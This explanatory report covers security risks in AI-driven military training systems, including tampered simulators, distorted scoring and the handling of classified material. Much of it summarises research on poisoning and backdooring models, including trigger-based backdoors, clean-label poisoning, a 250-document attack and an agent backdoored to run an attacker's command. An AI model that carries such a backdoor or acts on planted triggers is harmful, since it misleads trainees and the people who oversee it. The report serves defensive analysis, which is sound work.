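# Security of AI-driven training systems: poisoned data, manipulated simulators and the protection of classified material

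## What an AI-driven training system contains and what an attacker could want

An AI-driven training system uses artificial intelligence to teach people a job and measure how well they do it. The Partnership for Peace Consortium's *AI in Military ETEE ADL* (2025), a paper from a network of defence academies in NATO and partner countries, lists tutoring platforms, adaptive learning engines, conversational agents and scenario generators. Simulated opponents and automatic scoring also belong on the list. Armed forces like these systems because instructors, fuel and flying hours are expensive. But the systems run on data, some of it secret, and they shape what a soldier or pilot practises. An adversary who broke into one could copy the secret data, or alter the lessons so that trainees learn the wrong thing and get good marks for it.

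In this field, "training" can mean teaching people or fitting an AI model to data, which this report calls "model training". Simulators can be used both to teach pilots and to produce the software that flies beside or against them. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes AI agents, programs that choose their own actions, flying the Swedish Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range after model training in simulation. A fault planted in a shared simulator could therefore affect both the pilots and the software.

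### Following the data through a flight simulator

The US Air Force's Experiential Air Refueling Lightweight simulator (EARL) is a small real system with most of the relevant parts. It teaches pilots to fly close behind a tanker aircraft and take on fuel. Halldale's *VR Air Refueling Training Spreads Across Air Force* describes EARL as about the size of an exercise bike, with a virtual-reality headset, force-feedback controls and a detailed model of the airflow. A companion simulator trains the boom operator, who steers the tanker's refuelling pipe, and a network can link the two so that people at different bases can practise the same refuelling together.

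EARL also scores the pilot's performance. Green's *Inaugural EARL Cup showcases next generation defense technology for training aircrews* describes a competition in June 2026 where a "virtual instructor" produced live scores from measures such as closure rate, contact position and sustained contact time, and a leaderboard showed the standings. Green, an outreach manager at the Cyber Innovation Center in Louisiana, credits the platform with "AI-enabled instruction" but doesn't explain what the AI does.

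Air combat training needs a simulated enemy, unlike refuelling practice, and therefore uses more sensitive data. Suppose a fighter squadron has several linked simulators in which AI flies the opposing aircraft, and an AI tutor debriefs each pilot afterwards. The data starts as tactics manuals, performance figures for the squadron's own jets, intelligence reports on the enemy's jets, and radar and cockpit recordings from earlier flights. Real projects already collect similar material. For a one-day wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College, students and instructors built an AI agent that held 128,000 data points, including joint doctrine and "enemy battle books" (Hauck, 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*).

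Some of the material is used to train models. Engineers might train the AI opponent by having it fly a very large number of simulated fights and rewarding the manoeuvres that win. They might train the scoring model on old flights that human instructors have graded. The source material shapes the numerical settings that determine how the opponent turns and how the scorer rates flying, but the trained models do not contain it as readable files.

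The tutor can use documents more directly, through retrieval. A program first divides the manuals into passages and stores them. When a pilot asks why a missile missed, the program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the text it sends to a language model, which then composes an answer from them. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so staff can update the tutor by replacing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can replace a document can also change the answers.

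The scenario then sets the number and skill of the opponents, the weather and the weapons. The pilot flies it, and the simulator records every control input, radar selection and shot, with its timing. A scoring program turns that recording into marks, and the tutor turns the marks into a debrief. All of it goes into the learner record. *From the Analogue Warrior to the Algorithmic Strategist* (Karabelias, Zafeiris and Chontos, 2025), an overview of military training with AI, lists telemetry, behavioural measures, decisions and reflexes among the data that such systems gather into a profile of each learner.

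An adaptive tutor then uses the record of a learner's past performance to choose the next exercise, its difficulty and the help on offer. If the scores show weak defensive flying, the pilot gets more practice at it. This feedback loop is the technology's main selling point, but it also lets one wrong score distort later training. If the scorer overrates a pilot's defensive flying, the mark sheet will be wrong and so will the syllabus based on it, even though every program in the chain may be working as its makers intended.

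### Live, virtual and constructive training

Military trainers classify simulation by whether the people and equipment are real. In live training, real people operate real equipment, as when two pilots practise dogfighting in the air. In virtual training, real people operate simulated equipment, which covers both EARL and the squadron's simulators. In constructive training, the people are simulated too, and software moves the tanks, ships or aircraft. These units, whether friendly, enemy or neutral, are called computer-generated forces. They traditionally follow scripts and fixed rules, but an AI opponent is a computer-generated force that adapts.

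Exercises increasingly combine the three. *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones* (Hunter, 2022) described fighter pilots flying missions against some enemies that were physically present and others that were not. In September 2026, *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* (Singsit, 2026) reported the first flight to connect an airborne T-7A Red Hawk, the US Air Force's new training jet, with the programme's ground simulators. False data on such a link could mislead a pilot in flight.

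Connecting simulators is hard. The F-35 has built-in training software, but Navy Captain James Rorer, who runs training systems for the F-35 programme, told a conference that this software "doesn't talk with" the other aircraft in a carrier's air wing. Luckenbaugh (2025) reports in *F-35 Program Office Fielding New Simulators for Mission Training* that the Navy has been pressing the programme to fix this so that an air wing can exercise as a unit before it deploys.

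Two standards are used to connect many of the simulators. The first, Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), defines the messages by which simulators report what their units are doing, such as where an aircraft is, how fast it is moving and what it has just fired. There is usually no central referee, and each simulator builds its own picture of the battle from the messages it receives.

The High Level Architecture (HLA) connects simulators through shared software that passes data between them. Each connected program is called a federate, and together they form a federation. A federate declares which kinds of data it will supply and which it will receive, and the shared software delivers data based on these declarations.

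### What is in service and what is on trial

Announcements about AI in military training often don't make clear whether a system exists or is only planned. EARL is an existing product. Halldale reported in December 2026 that it was going to eight operational wings and commands, and that student B-52 bomber pilots who followed structured EARL practice reached proficiency with an average of 1.7 fewer aircraft sorties and 39 fewer minutes in the air. D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Uses Virtual Reality to Improve B-52 Air Refueling Training* that the service also credits EARL for students who made contact with the tanker on their first live flight. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, a facility that the US Air Force and Navy run for practising whole missions, is also in service. However, both systems are primarily simulators, and neither Halldale nor Luckenbaugh mentions AI.

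The US Army's learning tools contain more AI and are at more varied stages of deployment. Brawner (2025), in *Preparing for the Cyber Battlespace*, describes three from a research institute at the University of Southern California whose Army programme he manages. The Personal Assistant for Life Long Learning (PAL3) is an adaptive tutor meant to keep skills from fading between courses. Brawner writes that the work is "being deployed across the force today", but his evidence for PAL3 is a pilot on a university course in which more than 200 students reported that they had learned more. The second tool, a writing coach, had completed initial testing and was due for a study with 1,000 soldiers in late 2025. The third, AI-Assisted Revisions for Curricula (ARC), flags outdated passages in teaching material. It has the strongest evidence of regular use, as seven Army training centres were using it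 by August 2025.

ARC's changes to a curriculum go into PAL3 for delivery to students, so one AI tool edits the material that another teaches. Human instructors work with ARC and rated its effect on their productivity at 5.5 out of 6, but that score does not measure how closely they check each revision. If they missed a bad revision, PAL3 would present it to students as official course material.

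AI opponents for officers are mostly at the trial stage. In the staff college wargame, held in November 2025, 32 students in two groups gave their plans to the AI agent, which returned the enemy's reactions in outputs of about a page and a half. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a game with dice. The makers had built the agent in little more than a week, and they gave students and faculty two hours of instruction that included when to override its output. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the same college used a language model to play the superior headquarters in a final exercise. A few seminars at the Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication, the umpire's ruling on what happens after each move, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). Scenario writing is also moving toward language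 models. A Small Wars Journal article on the staff college's game cites GenWar, a Johns Hopkins University project that uses them to generate and replay scenarios.

The closest public match to the imaginary squadron's system is a Marine Corps University tournament scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that players will fight online against an adaptive opponent built by Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier groups. Afterwards they can question a language model about their game data to find their strengths and weaknesses. One cloud service holds the AI enemy, the networked simulation, a record of each player's decisions and the AI debrief. The tournament is open to reservists, civilian officials and contractors as well as serving troops.

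Other components are still only planned or hoped for. The US Air Force wants AI agents to represent "every entity" in its wargames, and a senior official, Eliahu Niewood, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that it plans to use AI for both the enemy and its own forces. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) adds that Niewood hopes to build "personas" of commanders to capture the fog of war, which he admits nobody really knows how to include. *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling* (Peck, 2026) reports that the service has also asked industry for AI that would analyse footage from tanker cameras and give crews quick feedback. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) argues for using AI opponents to teach officers. It warns that officers who know how exercises usually go learn to beat the exercise, and argues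 that an adaptive enemy would correct this. That is true only if the adaptive enemy behaves like the real one.

The most widely used systems contain modest AI, and those with more ambitious AI are small or temporary. In 2025, the Partnership for Peace Consortium similarly described many institutions as being in the early stages of piloting. An attack on today's trials would harm a few dozen students, but larger programmes will probably copy the designs being tested now.

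### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort possible harm to a system into three categories, including loss of confidentiality and loss of integrity. For the imaginary squadron, confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the intelligence reports, performance figures and pilots' records. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without authority. The simulated missile still flies as far as the engineers specified, the opponent still fights as its designers intended, and each pilot's score is the one that pilot earned. Training integrity depends on all of these conditions. It means that trainees learn what the course was designed to teach and that their scores reflect what it was designed to measure.

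Availability means that the system works when the squadron needs it. An outage can do more harm than expected because a successful simulator tends to displace the alternatives. Green calls EARL the only ground-based refuelling trainer currently available to the B-52 community, so during a long outage students would have to go back to training with real tankers, if any were available.

Protecting one of these properties can damage another. Unplugging the cable between two bases protects confidentiality but ends the joint exercise. Some failures also take longer to notice than others. People will notice a dead simulator within minutes, while a stolen file may go unnoticed until somebody else uses it. A scoring model that is slightly too generous could run for years, because trainees are happy with their scores and instructors have little reason to check them.

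### Classification, release and need-to-know

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. The United States has three levels: Confidential, for information whose release could be expected to damage national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. Below these is controlled unclassified information, which is not legally classified but still needs protection. It includes much ordinary military paperwork. The Pentagon opened a version of ChatGPT for such material in August 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

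Access to classified information depends on nationality and need-to-know as well as classification level. Release restrictions limit access by nationality, so an American document may carry a marking that bars all foreigners or one that admits only named allies. Need-to-know means that even a person with the right clearance and nationality must require the information for their work, so a Secret clearance does not entitle a pilot to read every Secret file.

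Training systems strain these rules because they bring together people and data that would otherwise stay apart. International officers were among the students in the staff college's wargame. Several countries fly the F-35, some with only 20 or 40 aircraft, and Luckenbaugh reports that those small fleets started the programme's shift towards practising missions in simulators. In the imaginary squadron, an allied exchange pilot might have permission to fight the AI opponent but not to read the intelligence engineers used to build it. It is hard to say whether fighting the opponent often enough amounts to reading that intelligence, and checking the pilot's clearance does not settle it. The consortium's checklist for judging AI in military education has a separate category for classified information and accreditation, the formal approval to handle such material.

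An AI tutor also routinely compiles learner records. One pilot's marks from one session are of little interest to anyone, but a year of marks for the whole squadron shows which units are ready to fight and which tactics they find difficult. American rules allow officials to classify such a compilation, even if every item in it is unclassified, when the combination reveals something that the separate items do not.

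The table shows what is at stake in each part of the squadron's system, whether the intruder is a foreign intelligence service or a thief looking for something to sell.

| Component | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could steal |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents and sensor records | Tactics, performance figures, examples used in model training | Doctrine, intelligence on the enemy, recordings of real flights |
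| AI opponent | How the enemy fights, and how well | The model itself, and clues to what its makers know about the enemy |
| Tutor and its retrieval store | Explanations, advice, the choice of next exercise | Stored passages, trainees' questions |
| Scenario generator and library | Which situations trainees meet, and which they never meet | War plans and assumptions behind the scenarios |
| Simulator and network link | Physics, positions of units, results of shots | Weapon and sensor performance, tactics in use |
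| Scoring program and learner records | Marks, pass decisions, the picture of who is ready | Strengths and weaknesses of named people and whole units |

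## What it means for training to be compromised

Most of the changes an attacker could make to the squadron's system would do damage by reducing training integrity, the match between a course's design and what trainees actually learn and are marked on. Because integrity is judged against the design, a simulator's price does not determine whether it has integrity.

Low fidelity means only that a simulator doesn't look, feel or behave much like the real machine. EARL, the compact refuelling simulator, is obviously unlike a bomber, and instructors can see what it leaves out and teach that part in the air. When Army aviators asked what their helicopter simulators needed, the US Army Research Institute found no scientific support for the belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people well. In a system failure, by contrast, the simulator stops or obviously malfunctions, and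 people stop using it.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from an attack because both can cause the same harm. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) begins with American Airlines Flight 587, which flew into another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving New York in November 2001. The pilot pushed the rudder hard in both directions, which overstressed the tail, and the aircraft crashed. US accident investigators listed the airline's simulator programme and the design of the rudder system among the contributing factors. They thought an unrealistic exercise might have taught pilots to respond to wake turbulence with aggressive control movements that worked in the simulator but were dangerous in the air.

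The fault in that exercise was accidental. The main difference between an attacker and a careless engineer is that the attacker can choose the fault, and would presumably choose one that matters in combat and that nobody checks for.

Flight 587 is a possible case of negative transfer, in which practice makes a person worse at the real task. According to research that Pennings and colleagues review, this mostly happens when two tasks are very similar but differ in some essential respect. A wrong number may therefore do more harm in an excellent simulator than in a crude one, because pilots have more reason to believe it.

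An attacker can corrupt what the course teaches, the simulated world and its opponent, or the measurement of the trainee. Honest mistakes have already corrupted all three. One of the ten training experts Pennings and colleagues interviewed described pilots who practised aborting a take-off within a second of an engine failure. They did this so often that, by the expert's account, 90% also aborted after a burst tyre, when the weakened brakes could no longer stop the aircraft on the runway. Each lesson was correct, but the choice of lessons caused harm, and an adaptive tutor makes that same choice. Flight 587 is an example of an error in the simulated world.

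Measurement failed in a Boeing 737 simulator when an instructor accepted a landing because it looked fine. The pilot had learned to rescue a late landing by keeping the engine power on. In the real aircraft, if the wheels bounce with too much power on, the panels that hold the aircraft down retract and it starts flying again. A scoring program that measures only how gently the wheels touch down would approve this technique every time. An attacker could also alter the stored scores without changing the program.

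### Chapman and Valle's two kinds of credibility

*Training Credibility in Cross Domain Events* (Chapman and Valle, 2012) presents a framework for describing damage to a simulated battle. Chapman and Valle worked on the network that joins the US Air Force's fighter, bomber and command simulators, which ran 2,251 joint training events in 2011. They were concerned with the Air Force's own security filters, which block or disguise classified data passing between simulators, but the framework applies equally well to changes an enemy makes.

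Chapman and Valle assume that skills carry over from the simulator to real flying when two conditions hold. The first, *ethological credibility*, requires the simulated battlespace to show the activity that matters in enough detail for the pilot and aircraft to perceive and adapt to it. The second, *ecological credibility*, requires the simulator to give the pilot the sights, displays and controls needed to notice that activity and respond realistically. If the squadron's AI opponent never turns away from an incoming missile, the battlespace lacks ethological credibility. If the opponent turns correctly but the screen draws it too faintly for the pilot to see, the simulator lacks ecological credibility.

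They also sort the effects of altered data into three kinds. A direct effect removes something, such as a radar signal or a permitted manoeuvre. A coupled effect leaves the simulated world looking normal, but the right response there would be wrong in reality. A schematic effect builds up over many fights, as subtle changes distort the mental map that an expert uses to judge what causes what. Pilots go on revising that map after the session is over. The coupled and schematic effects are the useful ones for an attacker, since pilots are fairly likely to report a missing radar signal.

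No one knows how often any of this has happened. Chapman and Valle describe degraded training as possible but unsubstantiated, partly because security rules restricted the data they could collect. They also had no objective measure of training integrity on the network, and the groups who wrote the filtering rules relied on expert judgement.

### Whether simulator skill carries over to the aircraft

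Chapman and Valle claim that no experiment can conclusively prove that skills learned in a flight simulator transfer to flying. In a drug trial, they point out, neither patients nor experimenters know who has received the dummy pill, but a pilot can always tell a simulator from an aircraft. They argue that the data shows only that people who practise in a simulator get better at operating it, and that the transfer to flying is assumed.

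This claim is too strong, because blinding protects an experiment from one kind of bias, and researchers can still compare two groups of pilots in the same aircraft without it. Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, reviewed studies going back to 1939 and found that simulator practice consistently saved flying time. But few of those studies covered air-to-air combat or ground attack, and Chapman and Valle were writing about combat.

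*Determining the Extent To Which Simulation Can Be Used to Train RAF Pilots* (Allsop, 2017) describes a Royal Air Force trial in which students learned each phase of the course for the Typhoon, a fighter jet, almost entirely in a simulator. Instructors then graded them in the air, and Allsop compared their marks with those of students who had taken the standard course, which included far more flying.

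Basic flying skills transferred well. Sixteen pilots went straight from the simulator to their first solo, 13 of them with a silent instructor in the back seat, and nobody had to intervene, even when equipment failed or the cloud came down.

The eight simulator students did worse at dogfighting, averaging about half a mark below the 22 in the comparison group on a scale where 2 is low average and 4 is high average. Allsop concluded that the simulator drew nearby aircraft too dimly to show the first dip of a wing, so students learned to react only once the opponent had visibly changed direction. A two-second delay can give the enemy more than 30 degrees of turn. In the simulator, the delay didn't put students at a disadvantage because the opposing pilot had the same handicap. Four of the eight failed the hardest phase, which was intercepting a slow light aircraft at low level. Their simulated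 radar had picked up its target from too far away and shown no ground clutter.

Allsop's trial had only eight students and compared them with course records instead of assigning pilots to groups at random. It could still show which phases worked and which didn't, which an air force needs to know. Chapman and Valle's claim still holds for combat itself, because test flights take place in peacetime and nobody can run a control group in a war.

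Testing pilots in a second simulator would be a poor substitute for testing them in real aircraft. Allsop cites a 2012 meta-analysis by de Winter, Dodou and Mulder on whether a moving cockpit improves training. The benefit was 0.73 standard deviations when experimenters tested pilots in a simulator and 0.10 when they tested them in real aircraft. The experiments with real aircraft were decades older, so the worse simulators of the time may explain some of the gap.

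### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Researchers put a number on transfer by counting the flying hours that simulator practice saves:

**transfer effectiveness ratio = (control group's flight hours − simulator group's flight hours) / simulator hours**

Both groups must reach the same standard in the aircraft. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, by Orlansky, String and Chatelier, reports 34 such ratios from 22 studies carried out between 1967 and 1977. The median was 0.48, so an hour in the simulator typically saved about half an hour in the air.

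In an invented course, students need 10 flight hours to qualify without a simulator, or 6 if they first spend 8 hours in one. The ratio of flight hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 6) / 8 = 0.5. If someone corrupts the simulator and students pick up habits that their instructors must undo, they might need 12 flight hours, making the ratio (10 − 12) / 8 = −0.25. Each simulator hour then adds 15 minutes of flying, so students would do better to skip the simulator. A medical trainer whom Pennings and colleagues interviewed reached the same conclusion about practising with a substitute for an emergency drug. Staff had used a simple salt solution that one person could prepare, but the real drug came in about 15 ampoules and needed several people, so they now practise only with real, expired medicine.

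A negative ratio does not prove sabotage, since the ratios that Orlansky and colleagues collected ranged from −0.4 to 1.9 with no attacker involved. With a spread that wide, a course would need its own baseline before anyone could call a low figure suspicious. *Pilot Training Next* (Wojton, Porter and Fedele, 2019) presents a method for estimating transfer under realistic, uncontrolled conditions, so keeping a baseline may not require a formal experiment.

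A high ratio also doesn't prove that training is sound. Allsop's dogfighting phase had a ratio of 0.84, well above the old median, although its students flew worse. The calculation counted the flight hours they skipped as savings even though they hadn't reached the same standard. Costs are also a poor warning of corruption. Orlansky and colleagues found that the median operating cost of a simulator was 8% of the aircraft's, so any ratio above 0.08 saves money if the purchase price is excluded. Corruption could lower the hypothetical course's ratio from 0.5 to 0.1, and the simulator would still save money on operating costs.

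The ratio also doesn't measure anything that the final test flight omits, and a peacetime test flight omits most of what happens when someone fires a missile.

### A missile that flies too far

Suppose that a squadron's missile, at a certain height and speed, can hit an approaching jet from 30 kilometres away, but somebody has changed the simulator so that it hits from 36. (All figures are invented.) A new pilot who fires at 28 kilometres hits in the simulator and would hit in reality. Firing earlier lets the pilot turn away sooner from the enemy's own missile, so practice in the simulator rewards longer and longer shots. After two months the pilot fires at 35 kilometres, wins 85% of simulated fights, up from 60%, and is praised in debriefs. In a real fight, the pilot would fire from 5 kilometres outside the missile's range and then turn away, leaving the enemy unharmed.

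Random error would do less harm than a steady overstatement. Suppose the simulated range is right on average but varies from shot to shot, with a standard deviation of 6 kilometres. A pilot who judges the range by averaging experience over *n* shots will typically be off by about 6/√*n* kilometres, which is 1 kilometre after 36 shots and 0.6 after 100. A steady overstatement of 6 kilometres does not shrink, and after 100 shots the pilot is sure of it. Real pilots learn from hits and misses and do not compute averages, but practice still tends to reduce random error and reinforce a steady one. An erratic missile also annoys pilots, who complain about it or fire from closer in to be safe.

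The attacker could hide the change better by also extending the range of the enemy's missile. Both sides would then fire early and the win rate might hardly change, much as the dim aircraft in the Typhoon simulator handicapped both pilots equally.

One wrong number in a simulator can also damage seemingly unrelated skills. Allsop considers a simulated radar that detects targets 10% too far away. This gives the student extra time to work the radar, leaving plenty for looking outside and holding formation. In the real aircraft, without that extra time, the student keeps looking at the displays and fails to hold formation. An instructor would notice the poor lookout but have little reason to suspect the radar model.

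### When instructors would notice

Something close to this happened in the Typhoon trial, in the phase that taught longer-range air combat. Staff had turned the projectors that draw nearby aircraft up to full brightness because dim images had spoiled the dogfighting phase. Students could now find their leader at a glance, so they stopped searching the sky. They completed about 20 simulator sessions like this before their live test. One of the first two students then failed the test, and the other met the standard by flying at half the normal distance from his leader to keep him in sight. Staff saw that the students were barely looking outside only after putting cameras in the simulator. Both students repeated the last simulator session with the projectors off, then passed a different live test with good marks.

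The fault therefore showed up on the first flight that could reveal it, and staff traced it because the trial's rules required them to ask after every failure whether the simulator was to blame. A busy squadron might just record the student as weak. A single failure is also ambiguous. Another student in the same phase failed with a low sun in his eyes, then passed a harder test on a better day without any retraining.

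Allsop argues that a less faithful simulator is tolerable when pilots fly a lot, because flying corrects their habits. Each hour that an air force moves from the aircraft to the simulator removes some of that correction. Flying also corrects only the habits that pilots use in flight. Chapman and Valle note that live training is especially constrained in the use of lethal or expensive weapons, so a pilot could fly every week for years without learning that the simulator had the missile's range wrong. A weapons engineer might catch the error by comparing the simulator's figures with test firings. Otherwise, it might not be discovered until a war.

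Routine evaluation might not help much in detecting compromised training. All the experts Pennings and colleagues interviewed, most of them from airlines, agreed that organisations do not commonly measure the effects of their training, partly because rules require so much of it whatever its effects. Several also worried about instructors who do not understand their simulator's limits.

An AI debrief could make the missile error harder to find. If the AI tutor takes the missile's range from the same file as the simulator, it will give the 35-kilometre shot a high mark and a plausible, expert-sounding explanation. The hit on the screen, the mark and the explanation would then all rest on one false number. One of the interviewed experts said that dominant instructors or co-pilots can overshadow less assertive pilots and pass on incorrect techniques. Whether pilots would defer as readily to an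 AI tutor is an open question, but the tutor would repeat its error to every pilot in the squadron, more than a bad instructor would reach.

The same tutor could expose the fault in its first session if its range figures came from a separate source that the attacker had not compromised. A human instructor who knows the real figure can also expose it, provided that the instructor still attends the debrief.

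## Poisoned data in the models that teach, grade and play the enemy

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The imaginary squadron's scoring model learned to grade from old flights that instructors had marked. An attacker who wants pilots to fire too early could change some of those flights or marks, and so change the model's grades, instead of altering the missile's range in the simulator. Engineers would find no faulty line of code, because the fault is spread across the model's numerical settings.

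### How a few bad records change a model

Training adjusts a model to make its answers differ as little as possible from the answers in its data. Suppose the squadron has 1,000 flights graded from 1 to 5 (all figures are invented). In ten of them the pilot fired from beyond the missile's range, and the instructor gave a 1. An attacker adds 11 flights with the same kind of shot, each graded 5. If the software measures error by squaring the difference between two marks, as is common, the best single mark for a group of similar flights is the average of their marks. Here that is (10 × 1 + 11 × 5) / 21, or about 3.1. The scorer now gives a respectable mark to a shot that would miss, even though the poisoned flights make up only about 1% of the data. A flexible model's marks for other flights would hardly change.

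Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write the attacker's task as one optimisation wrapped around another. Let D be the clean records, P the poisoned ones, and E(X, θ) the model's error on a set of records X when its settings are θ. Model training solves the inner problem:

**θ(P) = the θ that minimises E(D + P, θ)**

The attacker solves the outer one, anticipating the settings that will result:

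**choose P to minimise E(V, θ(P)) + E(T, θ(P))**

V is a set of ordinary test cases with correct answers, so a small first term means the model still passes its tests. T is the set of cases the attacker cares about, labelled with the wrong answers the attacker wants. In the squadron's example, T holds the long shots, each labelled 5. When the defender trains the model to reduce its error on the poisoned data, the model also learns to give those wrong answers.

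Cinà and colleagues describe the standard methods for solving both problems together as too computationally demanding for large neural networks. Researchers who attack language models mostly skip the calculation. They write examples of the behaviour they want and mix them into the training data.

### Lower accuracy, one wrong answer, or a backdoor

An attacker who only wants to lower a model's accuracy would choose P to make E(V, θ(P)) as large as possible. Swapping grades in the squadron's archive, for example, could produce a scorer whose marks made little sense. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which carefully chosen swaps multiplied the error of classifiers by 6 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast-cancer records. The attacker in that experiment knew everything about the model and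 its data. Cinà and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone could damage deep neural networks this badly in practice. Such an attack would also be a poor choice against the squadron, because a routine test would show that the scorer had stopped working.

Changing the answer in a few chosen cases, as with the long shots, is harder to notice. Checking the labels may not help either. In a *clean-label* attack every label is correct, so an instructor who reviewed the grades in a poisoned archive would agree with all of them. The attacker alters the records instead, so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. Researchers have done this with photographs, adjusting one picture until a network's inner layers represent it in almost the same way as a different picture.

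A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears. For example, an AI opponent might fight well in every acceptance test but turn the wrong way whenever the friendly side flew one particular formation. Pilots training against it would learn to trust that formation, even though it works only against the software.

These categories are less distinct in language models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing poisoned models, lists recent attacks in which a situation or concept, rather than a fixed phrase, triggers the behaviour. A tutor poisoned this way could give bad advice whenever anyone discussed a certain missile, however they worded it.

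### The 250-document result

Before 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings inside a model). Half of the models received 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received 10 or 40. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text.

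The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce when given a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each successive token is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of model training.

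Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The larger model was no safer, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The 250 documents taught the models one crude reaction, which was to produce gibberish when they saw a particular phrase. A tutor that overstated one missile's range would have to do so fluently, however the pilot phrased the question, and stay accurate on everything else. The team did not try anything like that, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a tutor give subtly bad advice. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier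 researchers had found complex behaviour harder to plant. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack in which they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that could occur in everyday work, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The clean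 data in the later stages had almost no effect on the backdoor. The poison also had almost no effect on general ability. Before those later stages, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%.

The effect depended heavily on the amount of poison. Using a rarer trigger and a single model per setting, the team cut the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005%, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. The smaller share was still 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. So 250 documents seem to be enough for a simple behaviour, but behaviours more useful to an attacker probably need more.

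*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to small amounts of harmful data, so choosing a bigger model does not protect against poisoning.

### How a military tutor would be built

An armed force would probably fine-tune an existing language model to debrief pilots rather than build one from scratch, because fine-tuning is much cheaper. Fine-tuning means training a finished general model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

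*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) publicly describes in detail how to train a language model on defence material. The team came from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems. They collected 8,119 public documents of US military doctrine and government guidance, plus ten years of official defence news, and used software to turn samples of this into 255,000 questions and answers. Their base model was Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download. To stop the model losing its general abilities, the team mixed in other people's data. The first round of question-and-answer fine-tuning included 939,000 general examples, so defence material made up 21% of the total. In the last stage, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, defence material made up 6.5%.

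A French project, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), similarly used an OpenAI model to write its defence examples. A "military" model may therefore contain a foreign company's base model, general examples from the internet and a lot of text that another AI wrote. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that organisations often get such examples from crowdsourcing or open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet.

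Fine-tuning is also vulnerable to small amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of the data and raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%. In a dataset the size of Park and colleagues', 0.1% would be 255 examples. A slant in a model's opinions is much closer to bad tactical advice than gibberish is.

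Text written by one AI can pass a hidden bias to models trained on it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests like converting a temperature. They then deleted every answer in which software could detect the bias. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the bias, including models from other companies. After this fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite about half the time, whereas models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never named the chosen subjects. The researchers suspect that faint patterns of wording carry the preference, but they haven't identified those patterns.

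The attack's strength depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 in 10,000, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. An outsider could not slip in that much, but whoever controlled the model that writes the examples could, and both defence projects relied on such a model. However, the tests covered only whether poisoning could make a model favour a country, not whether it could make one give false information about a missile.

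### Poison that needs clean data to work

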